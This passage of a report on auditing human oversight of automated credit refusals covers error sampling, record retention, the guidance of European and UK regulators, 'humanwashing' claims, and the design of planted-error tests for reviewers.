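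The audit also shows which people the appeal route fails. If people who received their letter by post account for 30% of the mistakes the audit finds but only 5% of the appeals, the paper form or the phone line probably needs improvement. The lender can make similar comparisons by age or preferred language if the law allows it to use those data.

The EDPS explains that sampling finds errors after the decision has taken effect and does not help people outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. A sample chosen that way will have a higher error rate than the lender's decisions as a whole, so the lender also needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. In its checklist, the EDPS gives 10% of decisions as an example sample size and asks for both favourable and unfavourable outcomes to be included. For this lender, 10% is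 1,000 logs a month, which would take about 167 hours to review at ten minutes each.

### Records that let someone check

The Uber case shows how long a company may need its records. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020 and further material in 2021, but Uber was not fined until August 2026. A company that deleted its review logs after two years could not have used them in its defence.

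| Record | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, score, model version and result | Whether the stated reason was true |
| Records the reviewer opened, time spent, decision and reasons | Whether the reviewer examined the case |
| The letter and review screen as people saw them | Whether the applicant or reviewer could have noticed the fault |
| Reviewers' instructions, training, workloads and targets | Whether they were free to disagree |
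| Appeals, evidence, answers and dates | Whether the appeal route worked |
| Impact assessments and test results, including bad ones | What the lender knew, and when |

The screen is the easiest of these to forget. If the lender moves the dates of birth to another tab in March, a log from February does not show what reviewers saw in April. Saving each version of the layout along with the data that filled it takes much less space than saving a picture of every screen.

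In an earlier text on AI, the ICO (the UK regulator) expected organisations to record every decision an AI system makes, and whether the person asked for human intervention, expressed a view or contested the result. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The lender should set a period that covers likely complaints, limit who can open old files, and remove names from files it keeps only for testing.

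### What regulators look for

No regulator discussed here has published a minimum catch rate. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well oversight performs. Until these exist, it wants outside auditors to examine how much reviewers rely on the system's output, when it appears on screen, whether the interface causes alert fatigue, and whether training and workplace culture encourage people to challenge the system.

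The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has written the most directly relevant guidance. It based its March draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), on research, court decisions and its employees' experience, discussed the text with other European authorities, and published the final version in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025) describes a four-part framework under which human assessors must consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs. One direct test is to plant a file in which the deciding fact appears in the applicant's letter but not in the scored data.

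In its August 2025 letter *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also urged the Dutch tax office to draw up a plan for checking its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules. An organisation that already has such a plan, with results, is in a much better position when it receives a letter like this.

British organisations are still working from draft guidance. The ICO opened *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which covers the new Articles 22A to 22D, for consultation on 31 March. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, it still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the draft's criteria for meaningful human involvement include reviewing the case while the outcome can still change, having the power to alter it, and being trained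 for the task. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) adds that the review must be active rather than token.

The ICO will produce a statutory code of practice on AI. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance. A lender that starts measuring now how well its explanations and reviews work will have a record to compare with the code when it appears.

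### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues argue that organisations gain from vague claims about a "human in the loop". Such claims can help them legally, because many GDPR protections cover only solely automated decisions. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, also left out systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to claim human involvement. The claims also give organisations someone to blame when a system fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the damage from the failure and protect the technology's reputation.

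There is good evidence that human review is often nominal in recruitment. The ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that many organisations that claimed to review decisions did so superficially or unevenly, so software was deciding about applicants without their knowledge. The sample is too small to show how common this is in other fields, and lenders may behave differently.

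Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), but the Dutch authority found that the deactivations were fully automated. Both could be true if the reviews came later or covered other cases.

There is less evidence of a deliberate plan to shift blame. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices. Employees were responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume, according to the EDPS. In Poland, advisers at job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Targets and instructions are enough to explain both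 failures, without assuming that anyone hired the staff to take the blame.

The motive makes no difference to the person with the wrong debt notice, and an assessor does not have to prove one. The assessor can ask how the results would differ without the reviewers. If the reviewers catch almost none of the planted errors and their reversals are no better than chance, the lender should treat the refusals as solely automated and stop telling applicants that a person assessed their case.

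Publishing the results would make false claims harder to sustain. The EDPS supports a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations disclose how well their human oversight performs in tests. Few lenders would voluntarily disclose that their reviewers catch only 30% of errors, so a regulator would probably have to require disclosure.

### Burden and gaming

Checking 50 files with planted errors a month, at 15 minutes each, takes 12.5 hours, compared with 500 hours for the lender's 2,000 real refusals. Constant observation is a heavier burden on reviewers than the extra time. Faas and colleagues include tolerable demands among the conditions for good oversight work, and a reviewer who knows that the software times every click may reasonably find the demands intolerable. The lender should tell staff that it plants files, count those files towards the daily limit, and keep individual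 results out of pay and appraisals.

That last rule also reduces gaming. If bonuses depend on the catch rate, reviewers will warn each other about planted files or reverse anything with an unusual date. Managers can also game the test by planting errors that nobody could miss. Someone outside the review team should write the files and base them on faults from recent appeals. The lender should always report wrong reversals beside the catch rate, so that nobody can improve one figure by worsening the other unnoticed.

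Planting faulty files can also change how reviewers behave. If the model improves until only 20 of 2,000 refusals are mistakes, 50 planted files raise the number of faulty ones to 70. Reviewers will then find errors far more often than in ordinary work, and will probably look harder. The lender could instead plant ten a month and combine five months of results, but by then it may have replaced the model and have to start again.
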